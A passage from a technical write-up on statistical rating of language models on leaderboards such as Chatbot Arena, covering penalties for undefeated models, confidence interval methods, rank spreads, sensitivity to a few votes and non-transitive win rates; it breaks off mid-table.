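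For the 2008 NFL season, Yan set ε to the square root of (ln t) / t, where t is the number of teams, which gives 0.329 for 32 teams. The theoretical justification is that, under certain conditions, this formula makes the estimates converge to the true strengths as the number of teams grows. It also makes the rating depend on the number of teams. For a 100–0 record against one opponent, it would give about 994 points in a field of 32 and 1,170 in a field of 427.

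### Whelan's four criteria

Whelan proposes four criteria for a prior in a rating system that should treat all competitors alike:

1. Swapping two teams leaves the prior unchanged.
2. Swapping wins and losses leaves it unchanged, apart from reversing the strengths.
3. The prior is a proper probability distribution, so its total probability is 1.
4. Removing a team leaves the prior for the remaining teams unchanged.

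The third criterion rules out maximum likelihood, which corresponds to a prior that is equally high at every strength. The fourth criterion prevents a model that has played no games from affecting other models' ratings.

| Prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal density at every strength | Fails criterion 3 |
| Equal numbers of fictitious wins and losses for every pair | Fails criterion 4 |
| Jeffreys prior | Fails criterion 4 |
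| Dirichlet distribution on the values of π | Fails criterion 2 |
| Independent bell curves (squared penalty) | Meets all four |
| η wins and η losses against an average team | Meets all four |

Whelan shows the Jeffreys prior's failure using two teams that play each other twice. The prior for two teams gives a 25% chance that each team wins once. Adding a third team that plays no games lowers that chance to about 22%.

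The method attributed to Conner and Grant is the second prior in the table, so it fails. Yan's version can also fail the first criterion, because teams that have met more opponents receive more fictitious games. An absolute-value penalty meets all four criteria, because it applies the same symmetrical distribution to each model separately.

Whelan's criteria favour the squared penalty and Newman's prior, but they do not determine a dominant model's rating, because both families have a free parameter that can change the 100–0 model's rating by hundreds of points. They also concern fairness between competitors whose records are the only evidence. A leaderboard operator might know more, such as that a new model succeeds a highly rated one, but using that knowledge would violate the first criterion.

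### How the remedies affect ratings and ranks

With any of these remedies, a perfect record's rating depends on its length:

| Record | Half the squared strength | Newman's prior | Firth's correction | 0.01 times the squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 284 | 417 | 529 | 810 |
| 100–0 | 584 | 802 | 921 | 1,151 |
| 1,000–0 | 911 | 1,200 | 1,320 | 1,505 |
| 10,000–0 | 1,256 | 1,600 | 1,720 | 1,867 |

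Every row has a 100% win rate. A longer perfect record is stronger evidence of a large gap, so it makes sense for the rating to rise. But an undefeated model's published rating can keep climbing just because it stays on the site and collects more votes.

The difference between the lowest and highest estimates grows from 526 points after ten wins without a loss to 611 after 10,000, even though more data usually makes the choice of prior less important. Losses bring the estimates closer together. For a 990–10 record, the four remedies give ratings between 736 and 797, while the unpenalised estimate is 798.

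The choice can therefore decide which of two models ranks first. Compare that 990–10 model with a newcomer that has won all 20 of its battles against the same opponent:

| Remedy | 20–0 model | 990–10 model | Higher-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared strength | 370 | 736 | 990–10 |
| Newman's prior | 529 | 782 | 990–10 |
| Firth's correction | 645 | 790 | 990–10 |
| 0.01 times the squared strength | 911 | 797 | 20–0 |

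Without a penalty, the newcomer would be infinitely far ahead. Ranking the model with the longer record first is more cautious, since a model that wins 95% of its battles has a 36% chance of winning 20 in a row. A minimum number of votes, such as Arena's 1,000, keeps models with the shortest records off the list, but the ratings of models that have won nearly all of their 1,000 still depend on the penalty.

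The centre of shrinkage also matters. The example places the opponent at the centre, but a real opponent may be stronger or weaker than average. This changes the fitted gap between the two models:

| Opponent's position | Half the squared strength | Newman's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points above the centre | 504 | 799 |
| At the centre | 584 | 802 |
| 400 points below the centre | 701 | 828 |

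The squared penalty is much more sensitive to the centre because its slope depends on the distance from it. This is a practical argument for Newman's prior when a leaderboard includes a wide range of models.

An ordinary penalised fit pulls ratings toward the average of all the models on the list. Stanford's *STATS 50 Bradley Terry* states that a squared penalty makes the estimated strengths average zero, and compares the effect to regression to the mean. The notes use a least-squares version of the model, but the strengths also average zero in the logistic version. Adding weak old models lowers the average, which leaves a dominant model further above it and increases the penalty on that model. Shifting all the ratings after the fit does not change the gaps between them, but fixing an anchor model's strength at zero during the fit does, because the penalty then pulls ratings toward the anchor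 instead of the average.

### Choosing a penalty by held-out prediction

The Stanford notes recommend choosing the penalty strength λ by cross-validation. For each candidate value of λ, the operator splits the votes into several parts, fits the model to all but one, and scores its predictions on the part left out. After repeating this for each part, the operator selects the λ with the best average score.

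This is better than accepting a default because it bases the amount of shrinkage on how far apart the models seem to be. It also directly tests whether ratings predict the results of future battles, as they are supposed to.

But cross-validation gives little information about how strong the penalty should be for an undefeated model. All its held-out battles are wins too, so a weaker penalty, which gives it a higher rating, always predicts them better, and no penalty predicts them best. The choice of penalty therefore depends on the battles between ordinary models, and the penalty that best predicts battles between models 50 points apart may be wrong for one 1,000 points ahead.

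The score also hardly distinguishes between very large gaps. Suppose a model's true lead is 1,200 points, so that it loses one battle in 1,000. A forecast based on a lead of 1,151 points would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.0079 per battle, and one based on 1,600 points would have a loss of 0.0093. Guessing 50% for every battle would give 0.69. If the dominant model appeared in only 1% of all battles, the difference between the two forecasts would barely affect the leaderboard's average loss.

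Whelan also points to a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of strengths from the data along with the strengths. The prior is then weaker when competitors differ widely in strength than when they are closely matched. This approach still assumes that the dominant model's strength comes from the same distribution as the others, which is in doubt if that model represents a sudden advance.

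### Leaving models unrated and capping the gap

The most cautious remedy is to leave an undefeated model unrated. Newman did this with several real datasets, removing players until the maximum-likelihood estimates existed. Newman dropped three of the 66 animals from a study of dominance among wild vervet monkeys, and for a set of international football matches kept only the largest group of teams linked by chains of wins in both directions.

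Removing a few players does little harm when testing an algorithm, but on a leaderboard it could remove the best model. It would be better to place the model at the top and write "above the rated range" instead of a rating, which adds no assumption beyond the votes. But one unexpected loss would suddenly replace the label with a rating. Leaving out models with fewer than, say, ten losses would make that change less abrupt, but it would also hide some ratings that are only moderately uncertain.

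Chess has a different safeguard. FIDE, the international chess federation, has traditionally counted rating differences above 400 points as 400 when calculating expected scores. In the leaderboard formula, that would cap the favourite's expected score at 10/11, or about 91%. A much stronger player would then always gain some points for a win, and would lose slightly fewer for an upset than without the cap.

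This cap lets an undefeated player's rating grow without limit, and it removes the slowdown that normally restrains online Elo. With K = 4, two models that start level are 400 points apart after one beats the other about 245 times in a row. Each further win adds 0.73 points to the gap. After 10,000 wins, the gap would be about 7,500 points, compared with 1,063 without the cap.

A cap would not solve the problem in a batch fit either. If the formula predicted a 91% chance of winning at every gap above 400 points, all those gaps would fit a 100–0 record equally well, so the fit would not determine the size of the lead. The operator could still report it as "at least 400".

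### The settings in leaderboard software

The early LMSYS program left scikit-learn's default penalty on. An old version of the *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression* documentation lists the defaults as an L2 penalty and C = 1. C is the weight on the data, so a smaller C shrinks the coefficients more. With C = 1, the penalty is half the sum of the squared coefficients.

Other choices in the program changed what that penalty did. Clayton's observation that entering every battle twice leaves the best-fitting ratings the same holds only without a penalty. With one, the duplicated data count twice as much while the penalty stays the same. The equation for the example becomes

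200 / (1 + e^s) = s

and the rating gap rises from 584 to 680 points. The program also used ln 10 instead of 1 in each row, which made its coefficients smaller than the strengths by a factor of 2.3. Half the squared coefficient is therefore only 0.094 times the squared strength. This raises the gap to 920 points. Finally, the program estimated both models' strengths instead of fixing the opponent at zero, so the penalty could place them on either side of the centre. That brings the gap to about 1,020.

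| Calculation with scikit-learn's default penalty | Rating gap after 100–0 |
|---|---|
| One row per battle, opponent fixed at zero | 584 |
| Every row entered twice | 680 |
| Also using ln 10 in each row | 920 |
| Also estimating the opponent's strength | 1,022 |

An operator could describe all four fits as "logistic regression with the default penalty". To reproduce a dominant model's rating, a reader would also need to know the scale of the columns, the weight of each battle and the centre.

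Arena later removed the penalty. The maintainers' reply in the discussion that eduagarcia started shows that Arena fitted the ratings published on 29 March 2024 without it. The FastChat notebook code that bryanyzhu reproduced in August 2024 also omits the penalty.

The penalty setting in Arena-Rank, the package that now calculates Arena's leaderboards, is less clear. LMArena's announcement describes reweighting and a new method for confidence intervals but doesn't mention a penalty. The example on the LMArena package page specifies only the number of competitors, so any default penalty would still apply. Running the package on a 100–0 record at several tolerances would be one way to check, since a rating that stayed stable across them would reveal a penalty and its approximate size.

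Some recent papers report the penalty they use. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) use AI judges to estimate the ratings that 55 models would receive from human voters. Their formula subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths, the same setting that gives 1,151 points in the example. They split each tie into two half-weight rows, so the total weight of the data stays the same and the penalty keeps its intended strength.

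ValueArena, which ranks contestants using several judges, adds a regularizer partly to stabilise the fit when a contestant's results are very lopsided. The ranking library Scorio offers each model with or without a prior, and one stated reason to include the prior is numerical stability.

These settings barely change the ratings of most models on a large leaderboard. A model that has won 5,500 of 10,000 battles against an opponent rated zero leads by 35 points, and a penalty of half the squared strength lowers that lead by about a hundredth of a point. For a model with a 10,000–0 record, the same penalty reduces an infinite lead to 1,256 points.

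## Confidence intervals when losses are few or absent

Leaderboards usually publish each rating with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value 95% of the time. The common methods give almost the same range for a model with hundreds of wins and losses, but they can differ by hundreds of points for a dominant model. Some give a narrow interval even when the votes set no upper limit on the rating.

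The width of the interval depends mainly on how often the model has lost. If all its opponents share one known rating, the usual approximation for the margin on either side of its lead is

margin = 1.96 × 173.7 × √(1/wins + 1/losses)

| Record | Rating gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500–500 | 0 | ±22 |
| 900–100 | 382 | ±36 |
| 990–10 | 798 | ±108 |
| 999–1 | 1,200 | ±341 |

For a dominant model, 1/wins is close to zero, so the margin is about 340 points divided by the square root of the number of losses. A 999–1 record gives almost the same margin as a 99–1 record, despite having ten times as many votes. The formula gives no margin for a model with no losses, because it would divide by zero.

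### The bootstrap

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals with the percentile bootstrap, which uses the votes already collected as a stand-in for all the votes people might have cast. A program builds a new dataset of the same size by picking votes at random from the original, and it can pick some votes several times and miss others. It then refits the ratings and repeats the process. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a model's refitted ratings.

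Clayton says that Arena ran the bootstrap with 100 resamples and published the median as the model's rating. Each limit of the confidence interval therefore depended on the two or three most extreme fits. Running 100 resamples took more than 19 minutes before Clayton reduced the time to eight seconds. The faster version draws a random count for each combination of model pair and outcome, which has the same effect as picking the votes one by one. The program in *elo calculation* uses 1,000 resamples by default and fits each one without a penalty.

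The bootstrap breaks down for dominant models because a resample can miss all of their losses. The chance that a resample misses any particular vote is about 1/e, or 37%. The chance that it misses all k of a model's losses is about e^(−k). The following table applies this to a model with 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, using a fit without a penalty:

| Losses | Rating gap | Resamples with no losses | Bootstrap interval |
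|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | 100% | No finite limits |
| 1 | 1,200 | 37% | 1,009 to infinity |
| 2 | 1,079 | 14% | 920 to infinity |
| 3 | 1,009 | 5% | 861 to infinity |
| 4 | 958 | 2% | 837 to 1,200 |
| 5 | 920 | 0.7% | 798 to 1,200 |

If a model has three or fewer losses, more than 2.5% of resamples give it no finite rating, so the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is infinite. In practice, the software prints a finite number that depends on when the fitting stops, as it does for any undefeated model.

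A penalty makes the upper limit finite but also determines its value. For a 99–1 record, Newman's prior gives an interval of 556 to 802 points, and a penalty of half the squared strength gives 485 to 584. Each upper limit is the rating that the method gives a 100–0 record. The second interval doesn't include 798, the gap that best fits the votes.

Bootstrap intervals are worse for a model with no losses, because every resample is also a perfect record. If each resample contains exactly 100 of the model's battles, every fit gives the same rating and the interval has no width. When a program resamples the whole leaderboard, the number of battles per model varies a little, which gives an interval from about 766 to 833 points for a 100–0 record under Newman's prior. This interval suggests too much precision because it reflects only the prior and the changing number of wins. A model with a true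 lead of 600 points, well below this interval, would still win all 100 battles about 4% of the time.

### Sandwich standard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary between samples, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The sandwich formula calculates it without any resampling. For a single unknown strength, it is

variance = (sum of squared surprises) / (curvature)²

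The standard error is the square root of the variance. The surprise in a battle is the actual score minus the expected score. The curvature is how sharply the log-likelihood bends at the best-fitting strength, and each battle adds p(1 − p) to it, where p is the predicted chance of winning. With many models, the formula uses matrices and is called a sandwich estimator because the surprises sit between two copies of the inverse curvature.

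For a 99–1 record, each win has a surprise of 0.01 and the loss has a surprise of −0.99. The squared surprises add up to 0.99, and the single loss accounts for 99% of that sum. The curvature is also 0.99, so the variance is 1.01. The standard error is 175 Elo points, and the interval runs from 456 to 1,140.

In this example, the sandwich formula gives the same result as the ordinary one, which divides 1 by the curvature. The two formulas differ when Bradley–Terry fits poorly, for instance if a model beats some opponents more often than its rating predicts and others less often. LMSYS favoured the sandwich formula because it remains valid in large samples even when the fit is poor.

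It also needs losses to work properly. If a penalty gives an undefeated model a finite rating, all the surprises are small, so the formula produces a very small standard error:

| Fit to a 100–0 record | Rating gap | Sandwich margin | Ordinary margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared strength | 584 | ±27 | ±165 |
| 0.01 times the squared strength | 1,151 | ±30 | ±872 |

The two sandwich intervals come from the same votes but don't overlap. The ratings differ mainly because of the penalty, and neither margin includes any uncertainty about it. The ordinary margin at least becomes very wide when the penalty is weak.

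The 2024 Arena paper compared sandwich intervals with a version of the bootstrap in two tests. The first replayed 213,576 real votes. In small samples, the sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap intervals but more stable. In large samples they were narrower, which is why LMSYS chose them. Both methods always covered the target, but the target was the fit to the full dataset, since nobody knows the models' true strengths. The intervals were also extra wide because LMSYS had corrected them to hold for all models at once.

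The second test was a simulation with known strengths, which checks coverage better. The researchers drew each model's strength from a distribution between 0 and 1, generated votes, and measured how often the intervals contained the true value in 20 trials. Coverage was close to the intended level for every number of models tested, and the two methods gave intervals of almost the same width.

The largest possible difference in strength in that simulation was 1, or 174 Elo points, so no model had more than a 73% chance of beating another. A 99% win rate requires a difference of 4.6. LMSYS reports similar results for many other settings and concludes that both methods should work under the conditions expected in practice. That conclusion is reasonable for models that regularly lose.

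These tests used the pivot bootstrap, which reflects the percentile limits around the original estimate. If the upper percentile limit is 50 points above the estimate, the lower pivot limit is 50 points below it. For a 99–1 record without a penalty, the percentile interval runs from 604 points to infinity, so the pivot interval runs from minus infinity to 993 and would include infinitely weak ratings for a model that won 99 of 100 battles.

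### Arena's change of method in July 2025

The 2024 paper used sandwich intervals, but the leaderboard continued to use the bootstrap. On 23 July 2025, Arena announced that it had replaced the bootstrap with a closed-form calculation based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators. M-estimators are estimates that minimise a total error over the data, such as maximum-likelihood ratings. By the theorem, the errors in these estimates follow a bell curve when there is enough data, and the sandwich formula gives the curve's variance.

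The main reason for the change was speed. The bootstrap has to refit the leaderboard for every resample, while the closed form needs only one fit. LMArena lists the closed form among the improvements that made its ranking package more than 30 times faster. Before switching, LMArena calculated intervals both ways and found them "in very close parity". The new intervals were wider than the old ones when LMArena also applied its new reweighting of battles.

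This agreement is what the theory predicts for models with many wins and losses. It says little about dominant models, for which the two methods can give very different intervals:

| Record | Closed form | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 500–500 | −22 to 22 | −22 to 22 |
| 900–100 | 346 to 418 | 348 to 420 |
| 990–10 | 690 to 906 | 705 to 958 |
| 99–1 | 456 to 1,140 | 604 to infinity |

The limits differ by two points with 100 losses, but the upper limits differ by 52 points with ten. A comparison on Arena's data would mostly cover models like those in the first two rows, because the site's leading models win only slightly more than half of their battles against each other. Close agreement also wouldn't prove that either method is accurate, since both can give intervals that are far too narrow for an undefeated model rated with a penalty.

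### Exact, profile-likelihood and Bayesian intervals

An exact binomial interval includes every rating gap at which the observed record would not be too surprising, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. For a 99–1 record, the lower limit is 496 points. At that gap, the model would lose 5.4% of its battles and have a 2.5% chance of losing at most one of 100 battles. The upper limit is 1,439 points, where the model would lose about one battle in 3,950 and have a 2.5% chance of losing at least one of 100.

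The exact interval extends 302 points below the estimate and 640 above it. It is lopsided because one loss in 100 is better evidence against a small lead than against a very large one. Both ends of the symmetric interval, 456 and 1,140 points, are too low.

For a perfect record, the exact interval for the rating gap has a lower limit but no upper one. After 100 wins and no losses, the lower limit is 570 points. A model with that lead would lose 3.6% of its battles and have a 2.5% chance of winning all 100.

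| Perfect record | Exact lower limit |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 140 |
| 20–0 | 277 |
| 100–0 | 570 |
| 1,000–0 | 973 |
| 10,000–0 | 1,373 |

A leaderboard could publish these limits as "at least 570" or "at least 973" without choosing a penalty. It could also use them to rank newcomers cautiously. The lower limit for a 20–0 record is 277 points, compared with about 690 for a 990–10 record against the same opponents, so the model with the longer record would rank higher.

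The binomial calculation works only when the opponents have the same known rating. A profile-likelihood interval extends it to a full leaderboard. To compute the interval, a program fixes the rating gap between two models at some value, refits all the other ratings, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. It repeats this for other values and keeps every gap where the fall is less than 1.92, a threshold that gives about 95% coverage in large samples.

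For the 99–1 record, this method gives an interval of 538 to 1,297 points. For 100–0, it gives a lower limit of 685 and no upper limit. That lower limit is less cautious than the exact one, since a model with a 685-point lead would have a 15% chance of winning all 100 battles. The large-sample threshold is unreliable when there are no losses, but the method correctly leaves the interval open at the top. Its main drawback is the large number of refits it requires.

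A 95% Bayesian interval contains 95% of the probability after the votes are combined with a prior. If the prior is a proper probability distribution, the upper limit is finite even for a perfect record. Newman's prior, which is equivalent to adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss, gives an interval of 572 to 1,440 points for a 100–0 record. Adding half a win and half a loss instead gives about 640 to 2,120. The lower limit rises by less than 70 points and the upper limit by almost 700, so the upper limit mostly reflects the prior.

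| Method | 99–1 | 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form, no penalty | 456 to 1,140 | No finite estimate |
| Percentile bootstrap, no penalty | 604 to infinity | No finite estimate |
| Profile likelihood | 538 to 1,297 | 685 or more |
| Exact binomial | 496 to 1,439 | 570 or more |
| Bayesian, Newman's prior | 498 to 1,047 | 572 to 1,440 |

Profile likelihood is the most practical of these methods when a model has a few losses. When it has none, the votes support only a cautious lower limit. A Bayesian interval is also reasonable if the leaderboard operator publishes the prior and shows how the upper limit changes under a different prior.

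### Ratings, gaps and the anchor

The examples so far give intervals for the gap between a model and its opponents. Leaderboards usually publish an interval for each model's rating instead, and that interval depends on how they fix the scale. If they fix one model's rating as an anchor, that rating has no uncertainty, and every other rating includes the uncertainty in its distance from the anchor.

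Wu and colleagues show how much this matters using a survey of favourite online activities during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, 52 members of a university department made 750 comparisons between 21 activities. The R package the researchers used automatically chose the first activity in the data, "Virtual Meeting", as its anchor. That activity had appeared in only eight comparisons, so all the others had very wide intervals. When the researchers fixed the average score instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had narrow ones.

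A dominant model would cause the same problem as an anchor. Suppose it has a 99–1 record against a field of ordinary models whose ratings relative to each other are well known:

| What the leaderboard fixes | Margin for the dominant model | Margin for an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model's rating | About ±342 | Small |
| The dominant model's rating | 0 | About ±342 |
| The average of 427 ratings | About ±341 | Small |

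The interval for the gap between the dominant model and an ordinary one is the same in all three cases, because changing the constraint shifts every rating equally.

The gap's interval can't be worked out from the two models' separate intervals, because their errors may be related:

variance of gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose two new models, A and B, have each lost only once or twice to the rest of the field but have played 1,000 battles against each other, with A winning 600 and B winning 400. Each model's lead over the field is uncertain by hundreds of points, so their separate intervals overlap almost completely. But A's lead over B is 70 points, with an interval of about 48 to 92. This interval is much narrower because the two ratings' errors are closely correlated. A result against the field that raises one rating also raises the other, and the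 covariance term in the variance of the difference removes this shared uncertainty.

To show how far ahead a dominant model is, a leaderboard should therefore publish the rating gap between that model and a named rival, with a confidence interval for the gap. The runner-up would be a natural choice.

### Rank spread

Arena also uses the intervals to show how certain a model's rank is. Besides a raw rank, which simply orders the models by rating, Arena publishes a rank spread from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

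best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

A model's best rank is the rank it would have if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the rank it would have in the opposite case. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

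Suppose a leader is rated 1,800 with an interval of 1,458 to 2,142, and no other model's upper limit is above 1,050. The leader's best and worst ranks are both 1, because no other model has a lower limit above 2,142 or an upper limit above 1,458. Its rank spread would still be 1 to 1 if its own upper limit were infinite. A clear leader's rank spread depends only on its lower limit and its rivals' upper limits, which are much easier to estimate than its own upper limit.

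An unreliable upper limit can still affect other models' ranks. A newcomer with an infinite upper limit adds one to the worst rank of every other model with a finite lower limit. When two undefeated models share the top, each has a rank spread of 1 to 2, which is appropriate if they have never been compared directly.

The formula can also be too cautious because it uses separate intervals. In the earlier example of two strong newcomers, A's 600–400 record against B shows that A is ahead, but their separate intervals overlap, so both models would have a rank spread of 1 to 2.

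Before introducing rank spreads, Arena ranked models using only the formula for the best rank. LMSYS proved that, with at least 95% probability, this formula gives no model a rank worse than its true one, provided that the intervals hold for all models at once. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for this guarantee, because on a leaderboard with 427 models, about 21 intervals would be expected to miss the true rating.

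### Votes that could change the result

Confidence intervals describe how ratings would vary if Arena collected a new random sample of votes in the same way. The usual formulas treat votes as independent, but one person can vote many times, and people with similar tastes may ask similar questions. This matters more for a dominant model because it has few losses. If one user cast three of the four votes against it, an interval that treats all four as independent is too narrow.

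Another check is whether the result depends on a few particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Testing every set would take too long, so they first estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. Their method can miss smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than they found.

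In a dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing just two votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and both times it judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's. The voters may have had good reasons for their unusual choices.

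Nearly every loss by a dominant model is an upset like these. Upsets are influential because a vote's effect grows with its surprise, which is the gap between the result and the predicted win probability. The surprise is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.91 for a loss to an opponent 400 points weaker.

Other leaderboards also depended on small numbers of votes:

| Dataset | Votes | Removals that changed the top model |
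|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 |

MT-bench was the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is probably because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models.

The confidence intervals can be correct despite these results, because they describe random variation, while the search for influential votes finds the worst case. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the votes from Chatbot Arena, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, the top model stayed first in every trial. When they used bootstrap intervals to decide which models share first place, the Chatbot Arena result became more stable, but removing 29 votes still changed the group at the top.

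*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding votes and reversing their outcomes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. They found five removals instead of two because their search used a different setup. Reversing a vote has the largest effect because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

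Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter standard, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake its rival by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, removing two votes reversed their order, and removing 19 separated their intervals. They note that their uncertainty estimates don't account for some problems, such as biased judges and similarities between votes on the same prompt.

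Removing a whole model had a broader effect. Deleting the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models by up to ten places.

A large lead protects a model's rank. Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting all battles that involved the second-placed model, which left the leader further ahead of its nearest rival. Changing the top model then required removing 38 battles instead of two. After they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63. The leader was still far from dominant in these tests. If a model had a 990–10 record against its only rival, making the two equal would require removing 980 of its wins or reversing 490.

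A large lead does not protect the rating, which becomes more sensitive to single votes as losses become rarer:

| Record | Effect of removing one loss | Effect of turning one win into a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500–500 | +0.3 points | −0.7 points |
| 990–10 | +18 points | −17 points |
| 99–1 | No finite rating | −122 points |

The top models in the Chatbot Arena data had ratings so close that two votes could change which one came first. For a dominant model, two votes would leave the rank unchanged but could move the rating by more than 100 points. Publishing the number of losses beside the rating would let readers see when such a large shift is likely.

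## How the gap between top and weak models depends on which pairs met

Two leaderboards could test the same models on the same kinds of prompts, collect millions of votes each, and still publish different rating gaps because they paired the models differently. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, the pairing distribution (how often each pair of models meets) affects only the precision of the estimated gap, and both leaderboards would reach the same gap with enough votes. If it is only approximately true, the pairing distribution also changes the gap each leaderboard converges to, so more votes do not remove the difference.

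Ordinary confidence intervals miss this problem, because they assume that the pairings stay the same.

### What the ratings converge to

With unlimited votes, each pair's observed win rate converges to its true value. Arena's text leaderboard has 427 models and about 91,000 possible pairs, but a Bradley–Terry fit has only 426 free parameters to describe them. Unless the true win rates happen to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, no set of ratings can reproduce them all, so the fit balances errors across pairs.

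The 2024 Arena paper by LMSYS defines that compromise as the set of strengths with the lowest expected logistic loss:

expected loss = sum over pairs of q × [−P ln p − (1 − P) ln(1 − p)]

q is the pair's share of all battles, P is the true chance that the first model wins, and p is the chance that the fitted strengths imply. Each bracket is smallest when p equals P. If some set of strengths makes p equal P for every pair, it minimises all the brackets at once, so the shares don't affect the fitted strengths as long as the battles connect all the models. If no such set exists, improving the fit for one pair worsens it for another, and the shares determine which pairs count most.

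At the minimum, every model satisfies the condition

sum over opponents of q × (P − p) = 0

This is the equation used to fit actual votes, with shares of battles instead of counts. A model's predicted win rate can be too low against one opponent and too high against another, as long as the errors cancel.

The sandwich formula remains valid when the rating model is wrong, but its interval is for a compromise gap fitted across the pairs that met. That gap may be far from the one two models would show if they met directly.

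Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of pairs. For example, if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A's results against C must put it 200 points ahead.

### Three models with several possible gaps

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. From the first two win rates, the Elo formula would predict that A beats C 90% of the time. Converting each win rate to Elo points separately gives gaps of 191 between A and B, 191 between B and C, and 241 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 382 points, which is 141 more than the third, so no set of ratings can match all three win rates.

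If only neighbours meet, the fit matches both win rates exactly and adds the two gaps:

A–C gap = 400 × log₁₀(75/25) + 400 × log₁₀(75/25) = 382

If only A and C meet, the gap comes from their own results, and B has no rating:

A–C gap = 400 × log₁₀(80/20) = 241

If all three pairs meet equally often, the fit has to balance them. A's results mirror C's, so B ends up exactly halfway between them. Let d be the gap between neighbours. In 100 battles per pair, A wins 75 + 80 = 155, so d has to satisfy

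100 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) + 100 / (1 + 10^(−2d/400)) = 155

At d = 149, the two terms are 70.2 and 84.8, which add up to 155. The gap between A and C is therefore 298 points. The fitted win rate is about five percentage points too low for A against B, and about five too high for A against C.

Other schedules give gaps in between. In this table, the remaining battles are split equally between the two neighbouring pairs:

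| Share of battles between A and C | A–C gap | Implied win rate for A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 382 | 90% |
| 10% | 349 | 88% |
| 33% | 298 | 85% |
| 50% | 276 | 83% |
| 80% | 251 | 81% |
| 100% | 241 | 80% |

Every row describes the same three models after an unlimited number of votes. The first direct battles reduce the gap most. Raising their share from zero to 10% removes 33 points.

Xing shows that, for win rates near 50%, the compromise is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its share of battles. When every pair meets equally often, least squares gives an A–C gap of 288 points, fairly close to the exact 298 even though these win rates are well above 50%.

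The gap between two models can also be larger when calculated from their direct comparisons than when calculated through models ranked between them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to judge answers from 20 models, including its own. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude-3-Opus. From these results, the Elo formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus is 164 points when calculated from their direct comparisons and 131 when calculated through GPT-4o.

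### How far real votes depart from the formula

Two studies have tested the formula on Arena votes, and both rejected an exact fit. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) analyzed about 1.5 million battles among 129 models. Adding a term that allows for rock-paper-scissors patterns improved predictions on votes not used to build it, by an amount that would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests if Bradley–Terry were true. A simpler extra term was enough to reject the formula for chess and tennis, but not for the Arena data.

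Xing measured the size of the misfit in the same 57,477 Arena votes in which two removals could change the top model. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 32 models and 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds came from loops that did not sum to zero. Random noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in 20. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, weakened the evidence, and chance would then produce a misfit that large 6% of the time.

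After a rough correction for noise, the average misfit reduced predictive accuracy by only 0.0013 bits per battle. The three-model example, with equal pairing, has a misfit of about 0.0093 bits, seven times as much. Changing the pairings should therefore move most gaps between typical Arena models by much less than in the example.

This is less reassuring for a dominant model. The most lopsided pair in Xing's data had a win rate of about 86%, so the test included no pair with a 99% favourite. The formula may be less accurate for such pairs, for reasons covered in a later section. Lopsided pairs also contribute little to an average over all battles, so a leaderboard could have a small average misfit even if its top model is badly misplaced.

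### A dominant player with a small lead

Tang and colleagues constructed an extreme case with five players. Player 1 beats each of the others 99% of the time, which would give a gap of 798 points in direct play. But only four pairs ever meet, all equally often:

| Pair | Win rate of the first player | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% | 798 |
| 2 and 4 | 70% | 147 |
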